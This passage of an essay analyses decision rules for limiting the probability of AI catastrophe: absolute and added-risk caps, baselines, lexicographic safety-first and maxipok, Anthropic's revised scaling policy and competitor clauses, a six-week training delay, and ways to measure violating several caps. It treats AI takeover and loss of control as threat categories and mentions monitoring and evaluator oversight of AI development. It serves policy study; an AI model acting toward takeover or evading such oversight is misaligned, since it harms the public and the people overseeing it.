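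How much risk a limit allows also depends on when its period restarts. If a government reassesses a limit of "no more than 1% over the next ten years" every January, the limit permits a risk of about 0.1% a year indefinitely, which adds up to almost 5% over fifty years. A fixed budget of 1%, starting today, would not allow that, but it counts risks that humanity has already survived, and it is odd to forbid a safe-enough decision in 2040 because of a risk in 2030 that did not lead to catastrophe. A rolling limit avoids this problem but does not cap the total risk over the long run.

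### Only the risk an option adds

Some people would rather cap what an option adds to a danger that already exists. Write b for the baseline, the course of events against which they measure the addition, and k for the largest addition they accept. An option is permitted if:

$$p(a) - p(b) \le k$$

If the baseline is an available option, at least one option will always meet this cap, because the baseline adds no risk relative to itself. That seems to solve the problem of the empty list completely, and it may also appeal morally to people who think causing a risk is worse than failing to prevent one.

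The difficulty is that the cap tolerates whatever danger the baseline contains. If carrying on as now had a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe, a cap on added risk would permit carrying on as now. And the verdict on everything else depends on which baseline one picks. In the original example, pause has a 5% risk, status quo 6% and race 20%. With a cap of one percentage point on added risk, four baselines give these results:

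| Baseline | Pause adds | Status quo adds | Race adds | Selected by expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, 5% | 0 | 1 | 15 | Status quo |
| Status quo, 6% | −1 | 0 | 14 | Status quo |
| Race, 20% | −15 | −14 | 0 | Race |
| A world without advanced AI, 0.5% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 19.5 | Nothing permitted |

Anyone who assumes the world will race anyway is using the third row, where the cap stops nothing. The last row is infeasible because its baseline is a world that nobody on the list can choose. A baseline that moves with events is no better, because if each step may add one point to the current risk, fourteen permitted steps raise the risk from the level of status quo to that of race.

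If one of two developers is racing, the other lowers the risk from 12% to 10% by racing too. This is true of both developers, so each can truthfully report that it is making the world safer. Together, though, they have raised the risk by 9.5 points compared with both pausing, from 0.5% to 10%.

The baseline is also a claim about what would happen otherwise, which nobody can observe. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states building AI first is one such claim. If he is right, a company adds little safety by stopping. But rivals may respond to what a company does. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 95% likely to race. Racing then carries a 10.1% risk and pausing 11.4%. If a visible pause would lower the rival's probability of racing to 80%, pausing carries a 9.7% risk and becomes the safer choice. So even a modest influence on rivals can change which option is safer, and estimates of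 that influence are mostly guesswork.

### Why Anthropic gave up its absolute limit

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy resembled a cap on the company's own models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". The limit was absolute, though it was not given as a percentage. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with version 3.0.

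The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The earlier policy promised acceptable levels of risk whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. In the two-developer table, this corresponds to 12% being higher than 10%. Anthropic gives no figures for this argument, and adds that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

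Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons in the announcement. It said it had hoped its capability thresholds would create agreement about when a danger had arrived, but they turned out far more ambiguous than expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk from them is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies finish after more powerful models have come out. Governments also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards that the old policy would have required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

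That last reason is an example of an infeasible requirement. Anthropic says it could have kept the old promise in name by defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that it chose to restructure the policy openly instead.

The new policy has two lists of safeguards. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security projects and a comprehensive log of its internal AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. The industry list is much more demanding. It calls for a strong argument that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that nobody, including the best-resourced states and the developer's own chief executive,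 becomes significantly more able to cause one. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

An appendix then sets out commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while the lead lasts |
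| All competitors with such models, or close to them, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

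The fourth row, in which the other developer races, falls in a gap between the other three. Anthropic has stated in its policy since April that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations that the appendix doesn't cover, but considering a pause is much weaker than a cap.

The policy handles the baseline with some care. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it makes this argument while judging that the industry's absolute risk is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge significant absolute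 risks even when its own contribution is small. This avoids the worst fault of a cap on added risk, which is that people can overlook the total risk.

Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. By then the appendix had become less hypothetical. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would be expected to without significant help from AI, plausibly in part because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US regulators on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos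 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, but that it was uncertain about this.

Outsiders can't easily check the judgement. METR, an independent evaluator with access to private data, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, the company's public report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Even if a model clearly crossed the threshold, the second half of the first commitment, which concerns competitors, would still need to be judged. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead will be hard to find.

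### The case against depending on competitors

The most direct defence of Anthropic's position comes from RogerDearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only 60% when somebody else in the race does.

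On those numbers, the risk is 20% if Anthropic wins and 40% if another developer does, so every cap discussed so far either rules out both outcomes or, at 20%, allows only an Anthropic victory. But a company can't choose to win, and if Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, staying in the race carries an average risk of 33%, against 40% for leaving it. This reduces the advantage of staying from twenty points to less than seven. If Anthropic's presence also made everybody hurry, adding seven points to the risk whoever won, staying would no longer have an advantage.

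Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's presence does have such an effect. He was replying to Amodei's November essay, but his objection also applies to the policy. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and others copy them. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this, but says that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so induces others to race as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers the safety standard at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, and so thinks this is a poor trade. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

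Both men believe that rivals respond to what Anthropic does, but they disagree about which response is larger. This is a problem for an argument that treats competitors' risks as unavoidable, because the race to the top is supposed to work by changing those risks. An analysis of added risk should include both the safeguards that others adopt and the speed that others gain because of Anthropic. Both are hard to measure, and the company making the estimate has a large stake in the answer. Lifland makes a related argument for letting governments block dangerous training. He thinks that, despite all its problems, this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities in the public interest.

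Other companies have also written competitor clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let it reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that the reduction did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It set no comparable test for when its adoption would depend on others.

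The clauses differ most when a company knows little about its rivals. OpenAI's clause kept safeguards in place until there was evidence that a rival had gone without them. Anthropic's commits the company to delay only when there is evidence that rivals are far behind or well protected. If two developers couldn't see each other's work, both would keep their safeguards under OpenAI's clause, while neither would be committed to delay under Anthropic's. But the first careless release by any developer can loosen OpenAI's clause, and its requirement to stay more protective than the careless developer is easy to meet if that developer has almost no protection.

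### A six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down although no commitment required it to. Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym quotes him as saying that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary.

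A developer evidently has more options than pausing and racing. It can give up a few weeks without leaving the race, and if it uses them to make theft harder, it lowers the risk from others as well as from itself. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" among such closely matched companies. But Lifland's modelling suggests that it postpones dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Most of the progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research does.

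Anthropic is also trying a shorter wait that could matter more, because it applies again to each new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

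Neither estimate measures how much safer the next model will be, though making it safer was the stated purpose of the pretraining delay. Better security could be worth far more than three days. But a rival deciding whether to slow down as well would want to know that the delay was real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks how anyone could tell, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, expects that an employee would expose such a public deception. Anthropic has begun to host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and they are better placed than a whistleblower to assure competitors that a delay is real.

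## Choosing the path with the lowest probability of catastrophe

Suppose a government has decided which options it has, what period to assess them over and what baseline to compare them with, and every option still exceeds the tolerated probability of catastrophe. The obvious response is to choose the option least likely to end in catastrophe. The government then abandons a limit it couldn't meet but still pursues the limit's purpose, which is to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

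The complete rule has two steps. If any option meets the cap, choose the one with the highest expected benefit among those that do. If none does, choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, and use benefits only to separate options that tie. This is a lexicographic rule, which ranks options by one aim and turns to a second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before looking at the second. A single score covers both steps:

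$$r(a) = \max\{c,\; p(a)\}$$

The government picks the option with the lowest score and breaks ties by expected benefit. Every option at or below the cap scores exactly c, so all the permitted options tie and benefits decide between them. When no option meets the cap, each score is simply the option's own risk. In the example with pause, status quo and race, the results are:

| Cap | Options that meet it | Selected | Risk accepted |
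|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Pause, status quo, race | Race | 20% |
| 10% | Pause, status quo | Status quo | 6% |
| 5% | Pause | Pause | 5% |
| 1% | None | Pause | 5% |

Under the 1% cap, the three paths score 5%, 6% and 20%, so this rule selects the pause, which has the lowest probability of catastrophe. The status quo's expected benefit is almost four times that of the pause, but this doesn't affect the choice.

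### From Roy's investor to maxipok

The second step is older than the first. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that an investor should hold whichever portfolio is least likely to end below some disaster level, such as the point of bankruptcy. Harry Markowitz published his own theory of portfolio choice in the same year. *Comment* (2009), a journal note on safety-first investing, contrasts Markowitz's investor, who maximises expected utility, with Roy's, who wants to survive economically. Roy set no acceptable level of risk, so his investor keeps giving up returns to reduce risk, however little is left.

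In 1977 Enrique Arzac and Vijay Bawa combined Roy's aim of minimising the probability of ruin with a limit on that probability. Their investor gives a portfolio a safety score of one if its probability of ruin is within the limit, and otherwise one minus that probability. The investor maximises this score first and expected wealth second. The name "lexicographic safety first" dates back to at least 1971, when Roumasset used it as the title of a discussion paper. In his later work on farmers, he credits the economist José Encarnación with showing how a ranking of this kind can ignore any safety beyond what is "safe enough". Roumasset likes the rule partly because farmers could follow it, whereas he knows of no procedure by which they could maximise expected utility.

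The philosopher Nick Bostrom's maxipok principle is Roy's rule applied to humanity. The name is short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern. It has no cap, so in the example it always selects pause, even when the lexicographic rule with a 25% cap would select race. If the cap is set at zero, the lexicographic rule becomes maxipok with a tie-break.

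Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against maxipok with an imagined case in which terrorists could soon use engineered diseases to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, even though the expected value of the future is 95% of its potential with that government and 99% without it.

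A 1% cap avoids the problem in this case, because refusing meets the cap and has the higher expected value. But if both risks were five percentage points higher, at 6% for refusing and 5% for the world government, neither option would meet the cap. The fallback would then select the world government, even though its expected value is about 90% of the potential value, compared with 94% for refusing.

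Forethought splits the effect of an action into two parts, one from changing the chance of catastrophe and one from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Applied to a move from pause to status quo, the split is:

$$\underbrace{(0.94-0.95)\times 10}_{-0.1} \;+\; \underbrace{0.94\times(40-10)}_{+28.2} \;=\; 28.1$$

The fallback responds only to the −0.1. One defense is that the second part is never large. Bostrom suggested that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If every future that avoids catastrophe is about equally good, nothing much is lost by looking only at the chance of reaching one. Forethought doubts that futures divide so neatly. For example, a dictator with permanent control of the world could make it anything from terrible to excellent, depending on what he wanted.

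How much this matters depends on what the government gives up by pausing. A few decades of slower growth would be a tiny part of a future lasting millions of years, so almost any reduction in extinction risk should outweigh it, as it does under the fallback. But if enforcing a pause required institutions that nobody could later undo, such as a permanent surveillance state, the loss could last as long as the future itself. The fallback would then be a poor guide, because it takes such a loss into account only when paths are tied on the probability of catastrophe.

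### What happens as the cap tightens

The best feature of the lexicographic rule is that its choice does not change abruptly when a cap becomes infeasible. In the example, pause is the only option that meets a cap of exactly 5%. No option meets a cap of 4.99%, but the fallback still selects pause. The same holds for any list of options. When the cap equals the lowest available risk, only the options with that risk are permitted, and the rule selects the most beneficial of them. When the cap is just below that risk, the fallback chooses from the same options in the same way.

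Tightening the cap also never raises the accepted risk. If the option selected under the old cap still meets the new one, it remains the best of the options that qualify. If it doesn't, any replacement that meets the stricter cap has a lower risk. If no option meets it, the fallback is to select the option with the lowest risk. So someone who wants to race can no longer get racing chosen by arguing for an impossibly strict cap.

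Someone who wants a pause can still get one by setting the cap anywhere below 5%. But when every option exceeds the cap, people who disagree about whether it should be 1% or 0.1% get the same answer, so they don't need to settle the matter. They also don't have to agree on the size of the risks, only on their order. If the three risks were 10%, 12% and 40%, pausing would still be the choice.

Finding the fallback option also takes no extra work. In *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024) study systems that must stay safe with a set probability. They explain that one can check whether this is possible by computing the safest policy and comparing its probability of staying safe with the required one. Anyone who has shown in this way that a cap is infeasible has already found the option that the fallback would choose.

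The rule's choice changes smoothly with the cap, but not with the estimates. If new evidence raised the risk of pausing from 5% to 6.1%, the rule would switch from pausing to the status quo. The order of the real options is also disputed. Soares expects a full shutdown to be safer than Plan A, and Kokotajlo expects the opposite, so both could adopt this rule and still disagree about which path to choose.

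### Cars, climbers and plans that can fail

Many controllers for self-driving cars plan a few steps ahead, carry out the first step, then plan again, keeping the probability of a collision below a limit. If a cyclist does something unlikely, the car may within seconds have no command left that keeps the probability below the limit, so the controller's optimisation problem has no solution. Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control*, point out that the usual recovery measures, such as full braking, may not be the safest response.

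Their own controller first finds the commands that minimise the probability of coming too close to the cyclist at the next step, then chooses the one that best serves other aims, such as saving energy. They prove that if the problem has a solution at the start, it will have one at every later step. The controller minimises risk even when a cap would allow more, so it is closer to maxipok than to the full lexicographic rule.

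In traffic, this sacrifices less efficiency than it might seem to. The method assumes that the cyclist's unpredictable movement within one step is limited, so when there is enough room, many commands carry no risk of collision, and the controller can choose the most efficient of them. Nobody offers an AI strategy with zero risk, and estimates of AI risk are seldom equal, so a government using the same method would rarely consider benefits.

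The controller minimises risk only at the next step, because Brüdigam and colleagues found that covering several steps would make it much more cautious. Doing the same in AI policy would be dangerous. In the earlier choice between waiting and building superintelligence now, someone who chose the safest action for each coming year would wait every time, although waiting is riskier over fifty years. The fallback therefore has to compare the risks of whole paths.

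Researchers who write planning software have studied a more general version of the problem. Standard methods look for the lowest-cost way to reach a goal and assume that at least one plan is certain to reach it. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) drops that assumption and distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, the loss is limited. For example, someone who remembers only on the day that she has a ticket to a concert in another city could hire a business jet or take a cheaper flight with a connection she might miss. If she misses the concert, she loses only the price of the ticket, so she can multiply that price by the probability of missing the connection, add the result to the cheaper fare, and compare the total with the price of the jet.

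Kolobov and colleagues' other example is climbing Everest. If the climbers put an infinite price on their lives and every plan carries some risk of death, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't rank them. They propose choosing the plan with the highest probability of reaching the summit, and the cheapest if several tie.

But a climber who really placed infinite value on her life would stay at home. The planner doesn't have that option, because its task is to reach the summit and the only possible outcomes in this example are success and death. The same omission would be easy to make with AI. If the government in the running example left pause off its list because it was determined to have advanced AI, the fallback would select status quo, with its 6% risk, as the lowest-risk option on the list.

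Planning methods also differ in how they compare plans with equal risk. According to *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026), one method counts only the costs of attempts that succeed, while another also counts the costs of a failing attempt up to the point where success becomes impossible. Applied to AI, the second method would count good years before a catastrophe in a plan's favor, while the running example gives them no value. Two equally risky plans could then rank differently if one brought twenty years of medical progress before the catastrophe.

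### A hundredth of a percentage point

Suppose pause still carries a 5.00% risk and a benefit of 10, and someone finds an option with a 5.01% risk and a benefit of 1,000. No option meets the 1% cap, so the lexicographic rule selects pause, the lowest-risk option, and would do so even if the new option's benefit were a billion.

Ranking the options this way is logically consistent. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, by Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, describes versions of expected utility theory that allow such rankings. These versions weaken the Archimedean axiom, a version of the continuity axiom that fixed caps violate. So the objection has to be that nobody should rank these options this way.

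A defender can reply that an extra hundredth of a percentage point matters when everyone is at risk. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which makes refusing that risk seem much less fussy.

However, the benefits can also include saved lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting if one considers only people who already exist. Haggstrom quotes him as saying that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies. At that rate, 800,000 people die in less than five days. If the 5.01% option ended those deaths one week sooner than pause did, it would save more people than the extra risk would be expected to kill, but the rule would still reject it.

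The defender can answer that extinction would also prevent all future generations, whose lives may be worth far more than any competing benefit. That is a good reason to assign catastrophe an enormous penalty, but the penalty would still be finite. Kolobov and colleagues show that a high enough finite penalty for failure gives the same plan as an infinite one. In the running example, any penalty above 2,810 units for a catastrophe makes pause the best option. For pause to beat the 5.01% option, the penalty would have to exceed about 9.4 million units.

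No finite penalty for catastrophe reproduces the lexicographic rule on every possible list of options, because someone can always imagine two risks that are closer together. Most supporters of the rule would probably choose pause over status quo but balk at choosing it over the 5.01% option. If so, they have in mind a finite penalty between the levels needed to justify those two choices, and they are on their way to switching to expected value.

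A more practical reply is that no estimate of AI risk is accurate to two decimal places, so the rule should treat options within, say, one percentage point of each other as tied and choose between them on benefits. But this can leave the government with a set of options in which each is beaten by another. For example, if three options have risks of 5.0%, 5.9% and 6.8%, and each is more beneficial than the one before, then the 5.9% option beats the 5.0% option on benefits and loses to the 6.8% option on benefits, but the 6.8% option loses to the 5.0% option on risk.

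Measuring the margin from the safest option avoids the circle. Under the 1% cap, the government would consider every option within one point of pause's 5% and select status quo at 6%. But under a 5% cap only pause qualifies, so tightening the cap from 5% to 1% would raise the accepted risk from 5% to 6%. Applying the margin whether or not any option meets the cap would prevent this, but status quo would then win even under the 5% cap that pause satisfies. Someone who wants the margin therefore has to loosen the cap as well. That may be acceptable, because if the estimates are too rough to tell 5% from 6%, nobody knows that pause meets a 5% cap.

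### No concern below the cap, and nothing else above it

With a 6% cap, a government following the rule moves from pause to status quo, accepting one more percentage point of risk to gain 28.1 units of expected benefit. It would have accepted the same extra point for a thousandth of a unit. With a 4% cap, it refuses the extra point however large the benefit. Lowering the cap takes the weight the government gives to that point of risk from zero to absolute, even though the danger and the options haven't changed.

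Brüdigam and colleagues object to the first half of this because a controller with a cap on the probability of collision will settle exactly at the limit, even if a much safer manoeuvre would perform almost as well. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, find that the best policy under a cap can be a random mixture of two policies. When every safe choice performs badly, the best policy may favour choices that are likely to be unsafe, behaviour they call "controversial".

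A government with a 10% cap could likewise draw lots between status quo and racing, with a two-in-seven chance of racing. The overall risk would be exactly 10%, and the expected benefit would rise from 37.6 under status quo alone to 40.6. Drawing lots does not work when the fallback applies, because mixing pause with any other path only adds risk.

The sudden change at the cap can also make a government abandon its own plans. Suppose the cap is 1% and a coin toss will determine the government's options. If the coin lands heads, the world faces a 2% risk whatever anyone does. If it lands tails, the government can choose between a path with a 1% risk and large benefits and a path with no risk and small benefits. Before the toss, planning to take the riskier path makes the overall risk 1.5%, while planning to take the safer one makes it 1%, so the government must plan on the safer path. If the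 coin then lands tails, the riskier path carries a 1% risk, which meets the cap, and the government switches to it even though it foresaw this result. This is an example of the failure of independence that Arzac identified in fixed caps. Maxipok doesn't have this problem, because it favours the safer path both before and after the toss.

The best reply is that people sensibly stop worrying about risks that are small enough. Roumasset's farmers stop looking for more safety once a technique is safe enough, and Britain's nuclear regulator regards risks below a certain level as broadly acceptable. If a cap marks that level, it is reasonable not to worry about risks below it.

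But a 1% risk of extinction is 80 million expected deaths, which is not negligible. A cap set at a negligible risk would have to be thousands of times lower, and no path to advanced AI has been shown to have a risk close to that low. We would then always choose by the fallback rule, and the cap would have no practical effect. So this reply defends the lexicographic rule mainly by turning it into maxipok.

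### Gambling below the disaster level

Roy's rule behaves oddly when the average result is already a disaster. Suppose results follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures their spread, and that any result below d is a disaster. Then:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. With a mean of −1 and a disaster level of 0, a standard deviation of 1 gives an 84% chance of disaster. Raising the standard deviation to 2 cuts it to 69%, because more of the distribution lies above zero even though the mean is the same. Under the rule, a path with a lower mean can even rank higher if its standard deviation is large enough. For example, a mean of −1.5 with a standard deviation of 4 gives a 65% chance of disaster.

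Pav (2015) notes in *Safety Third* that, for normally distributed returns, Roy's rule amounts to maximising the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return minus a reference level, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. An investor whose average return is above the reference level can raise the ratio by reducing the standard deviation. If the average is below that level, the ratio is negative, and increasing the standard deviation brings it closer to zero.

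Markowitz thought this appetite for risk below the survival level was a flaw in the utility function that such rules imply. Arzac replied that taking a risk may be better than no change for people trying to reach a minimum level of subsistence, and cited research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors. The Philippine rice farmers Roumasset surveyed in the early 1970s had a similar incentive. Fertiliser made their profits more variable, but it lowered the chance of falling short for those who needed the most income per hectare. However, the lexicographic rule explained only 53% of the variation in how much fertiliser the 67 farmers used, while a model that left out risk explained 58%. The incentive to gamble may have been real, but these data are no evidence that the farmers were following the rule.

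Ecologists make the same prediction about hungry animals. Suppose a small bird needs ten seeds to survive the night. One patch of ground always yields eight, and another yields either none or sixteen, with equal chances. Both average eight, but only the second gives the bird a chance of surviving. If it needed six seeds instead, the first patch would guarantee its survival, so choosing the second would be a mistake. Experiments with animals have given this theory mixed support.

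The bird is right to gamble because dying two seeds short is no better than dying ten seeds short. Extinction has no degrees either, so choosing a 69% risk of it over an 84% risk is hardly reckless. The objection is stronger when "catastrophe" covers outcomes of differing severity. In the normal example, the wider spread lowers the chance of a result below 0 but raises the chance of one below −3 from 2% to 16%. Permanent loss of human control could mean anything from a comfortable life under AI guardianship to something worse than extinction. A strategy could make loss of control less likely overall but make its worst versions more likely, and the fallback would select that strategy. Taking severity into account would require another way to measure a violation.

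A desperate AI strategy has the bird's excuse only if the cautious paths are themselves likely to end in catastrophe. Race, the boldest option in the running example, does not qualify because it carries a 20% risk when a 5% option is available. The developer who is certain that a rival will race is closer to having the excuse, since racing carries a 10% risk and pausing carries 12%. The clearest case would be someone who thinks that no agreement to slow down is possible and that the race will probably end in loss of control. For that person, relying on an untested alignment method could be the path with the lowest risk, even if the method will probably fail.

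Bostrom's argument is similar. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. If the catastrophe is the death of the people now alive, nearly all of them face it anyway through ageing. No option comes close to meeting a 1% cap, and the fallback would favour superintelligence even at a high risk of extinction, provided success would let most of them live indefinitely. If the catastrophe is human extinction, deaths from ageing don't count, and the fallback favours whichever path is least likely to end humanity. Bostrom himself weighs gains against losses rather than applying a cap. In a note on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to examine the question from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but left that for future work.

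Anyone considering a desperate gamble also has to be right that the situation is desperate. If the mean in the normal example is +1 instead of −1, the cautious path usually turns out well, and doubling the standard deviation nearly doubles the chance of disaster, from 16% to 31%. For someone who thinks the two means are equally likely, the chance of disaster is 50% with either standard deviation. The gamble therefore lowers the risk only for someone who thinks the bad case is more likely than the good one, and a developer who wants to race has a motive to believe that.

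## What counts as the smallest violation

A government that can't meet a cap may want to violate it as little as possible. With one cap, c, on one kind of catastrophe, that means choosing the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, p. Because c is the same for every option, the difference p − c and the ratio p/c both rank the options in the same order as p. Under the 1% cap in the running example, pause, status quo and race exceed the limit by 4, 5 and 19 percentage points, and carry 5, 6 and 20 times the permitted risk. Pause is the smallest violation on both measures, and would be on any other measure that rises with p.

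The measures can disagree when there are several kinds of catastrophe. MIRI's governance team, for example, rated its scenarios on loss of control, misuse, war and bad lock-in. Anyone who capped the probability of each would need to know whether it is worse to exceed one cap by a lot or all four by a little.

### Three caps and three answers

Suppose a government caps the probability of each of three dangers at 1%: AI takeover, permanent dictatorship, and war between great powers. It has three options, and each exceeds at least one cap. The numbers are again invented, and the excesses are in percentage points.

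| Option | Takeover | Dictatorship | War | Largest excess | Caps broken | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6% | 1% | 1% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

The excess of option a over cap i is zero if the option meets that cap:

$$e_i(a) = \max\{p_i(a) - c_i,\; 0\}$$

The government could minimise the largest excess, the number of broken caps, or the total excess:

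$$\max_i\, e_i(a) \qquad\qquad \#\{i : e_i(a) > 0\} \qquad\qquad \sum_i e_i(a)$$

Path A has the smallest maximum excess over any single cap, path B breaks the fewest caps, and path C has the smallest total excess. A supporter of any of the three could honestly claim that their path violates the caps as little as possible.

Two of these measures come from goal programming, a planning method that Charnes and Cooper developed alongside their work on chance constraints. The planner sets a target for each of several aims, then minimises the shortfalls. *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method* (Ogryczak, 2001) gives formulas for minimising the largest shortfall and the weighted sum of shortfalls. Jones and Tamiz say in *Goal Programming Variants* (2010) that the method's main versions differ in how they measure distance from the targets, "and hence philosophy". Counting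 broken caps is closer to what control engineers do, since they often have to decide which of a machine's constraints to give up.

One formula covers all three measures:

$$\sum_i e_i(a)^m$$

The exponent m sets how bad each further point of excess is compared with the one before. With m = 1, the measure is the total excess. With m = 2, an excess of two points counts four times as much as an excess of one. As m grows, the largest excess comes to decide the result, and as m shrinks towards zero, the measure approaches the number of broken caps. B wins if m is below about 0.46, C wins between there and about 1.39, and A wins above that. *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2016) uses a family of distances of this kind to derive the ethical principles of all three thinkers as special cases.

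### The moral case for each measure

Ogryczak connects the largest shortfall with the philosopher John Rawls, who ranked societies by how their worst-off members fare, then by the next worst-off if there is a tie. In the example, caps take the place of people. The analogy works if each catastrophe threatens a different group, since A then leaves no group facing much more risk than another. But a takeover, a global dictatorship and a great-power war would mostly hit the same people. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 5.9% under A and 5.4% under C, so someone exposed to all three has little reason to prefer A just because its risk is evenly divided.

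Minimising only the largest excess can also select an option that is plainly worse than another. Suppose a fourth option has a 2% risk of takeover and a 1% risk each of dictatorship and war. Its largest excess is one percentage point, the same as A's, but it is safer than A on two dangers and equal on the third. Ogryczak warns that typical software chooses between such tied options essentially at random. Breaking ties by total excess, or by comparing the next-largest excesses as Rawls would, prevents the worse option from being chosen.

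The total excess fits Jeremy Bentham's view that harms should simply be added up. In this example it also selects the option with the lowest chance of any catastrophe, but it doesn't always do so, because it ignores reductions in risk below a cap. An option with a 3.6% risk of takeover and no risk of dictatorship or war would have a total excess of 2.6 points. It would rank behind C, which has 2.5, even though C is more likely to end in some catastrophe. Classical goal programming has the same limitation, since it treats no result as better than exactly meeting the targets.

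Counting broken caps suits someone who regards each cap as a promise, or as a right that a government either respects or violates. B breaks only one of the three. But the count doesn't measure how far a path exceeds a cap, so B would still win with a 60% risk of takeover. The count is also very sensitive to small errors. If B's risks of dictatorship and war were 1.01% instead of 1%, it would break all three caps and lose to C. Because estimates of AI risk are so rough, this sensitivity makes the count the weakest of the three measures.

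### Different limits for different harms

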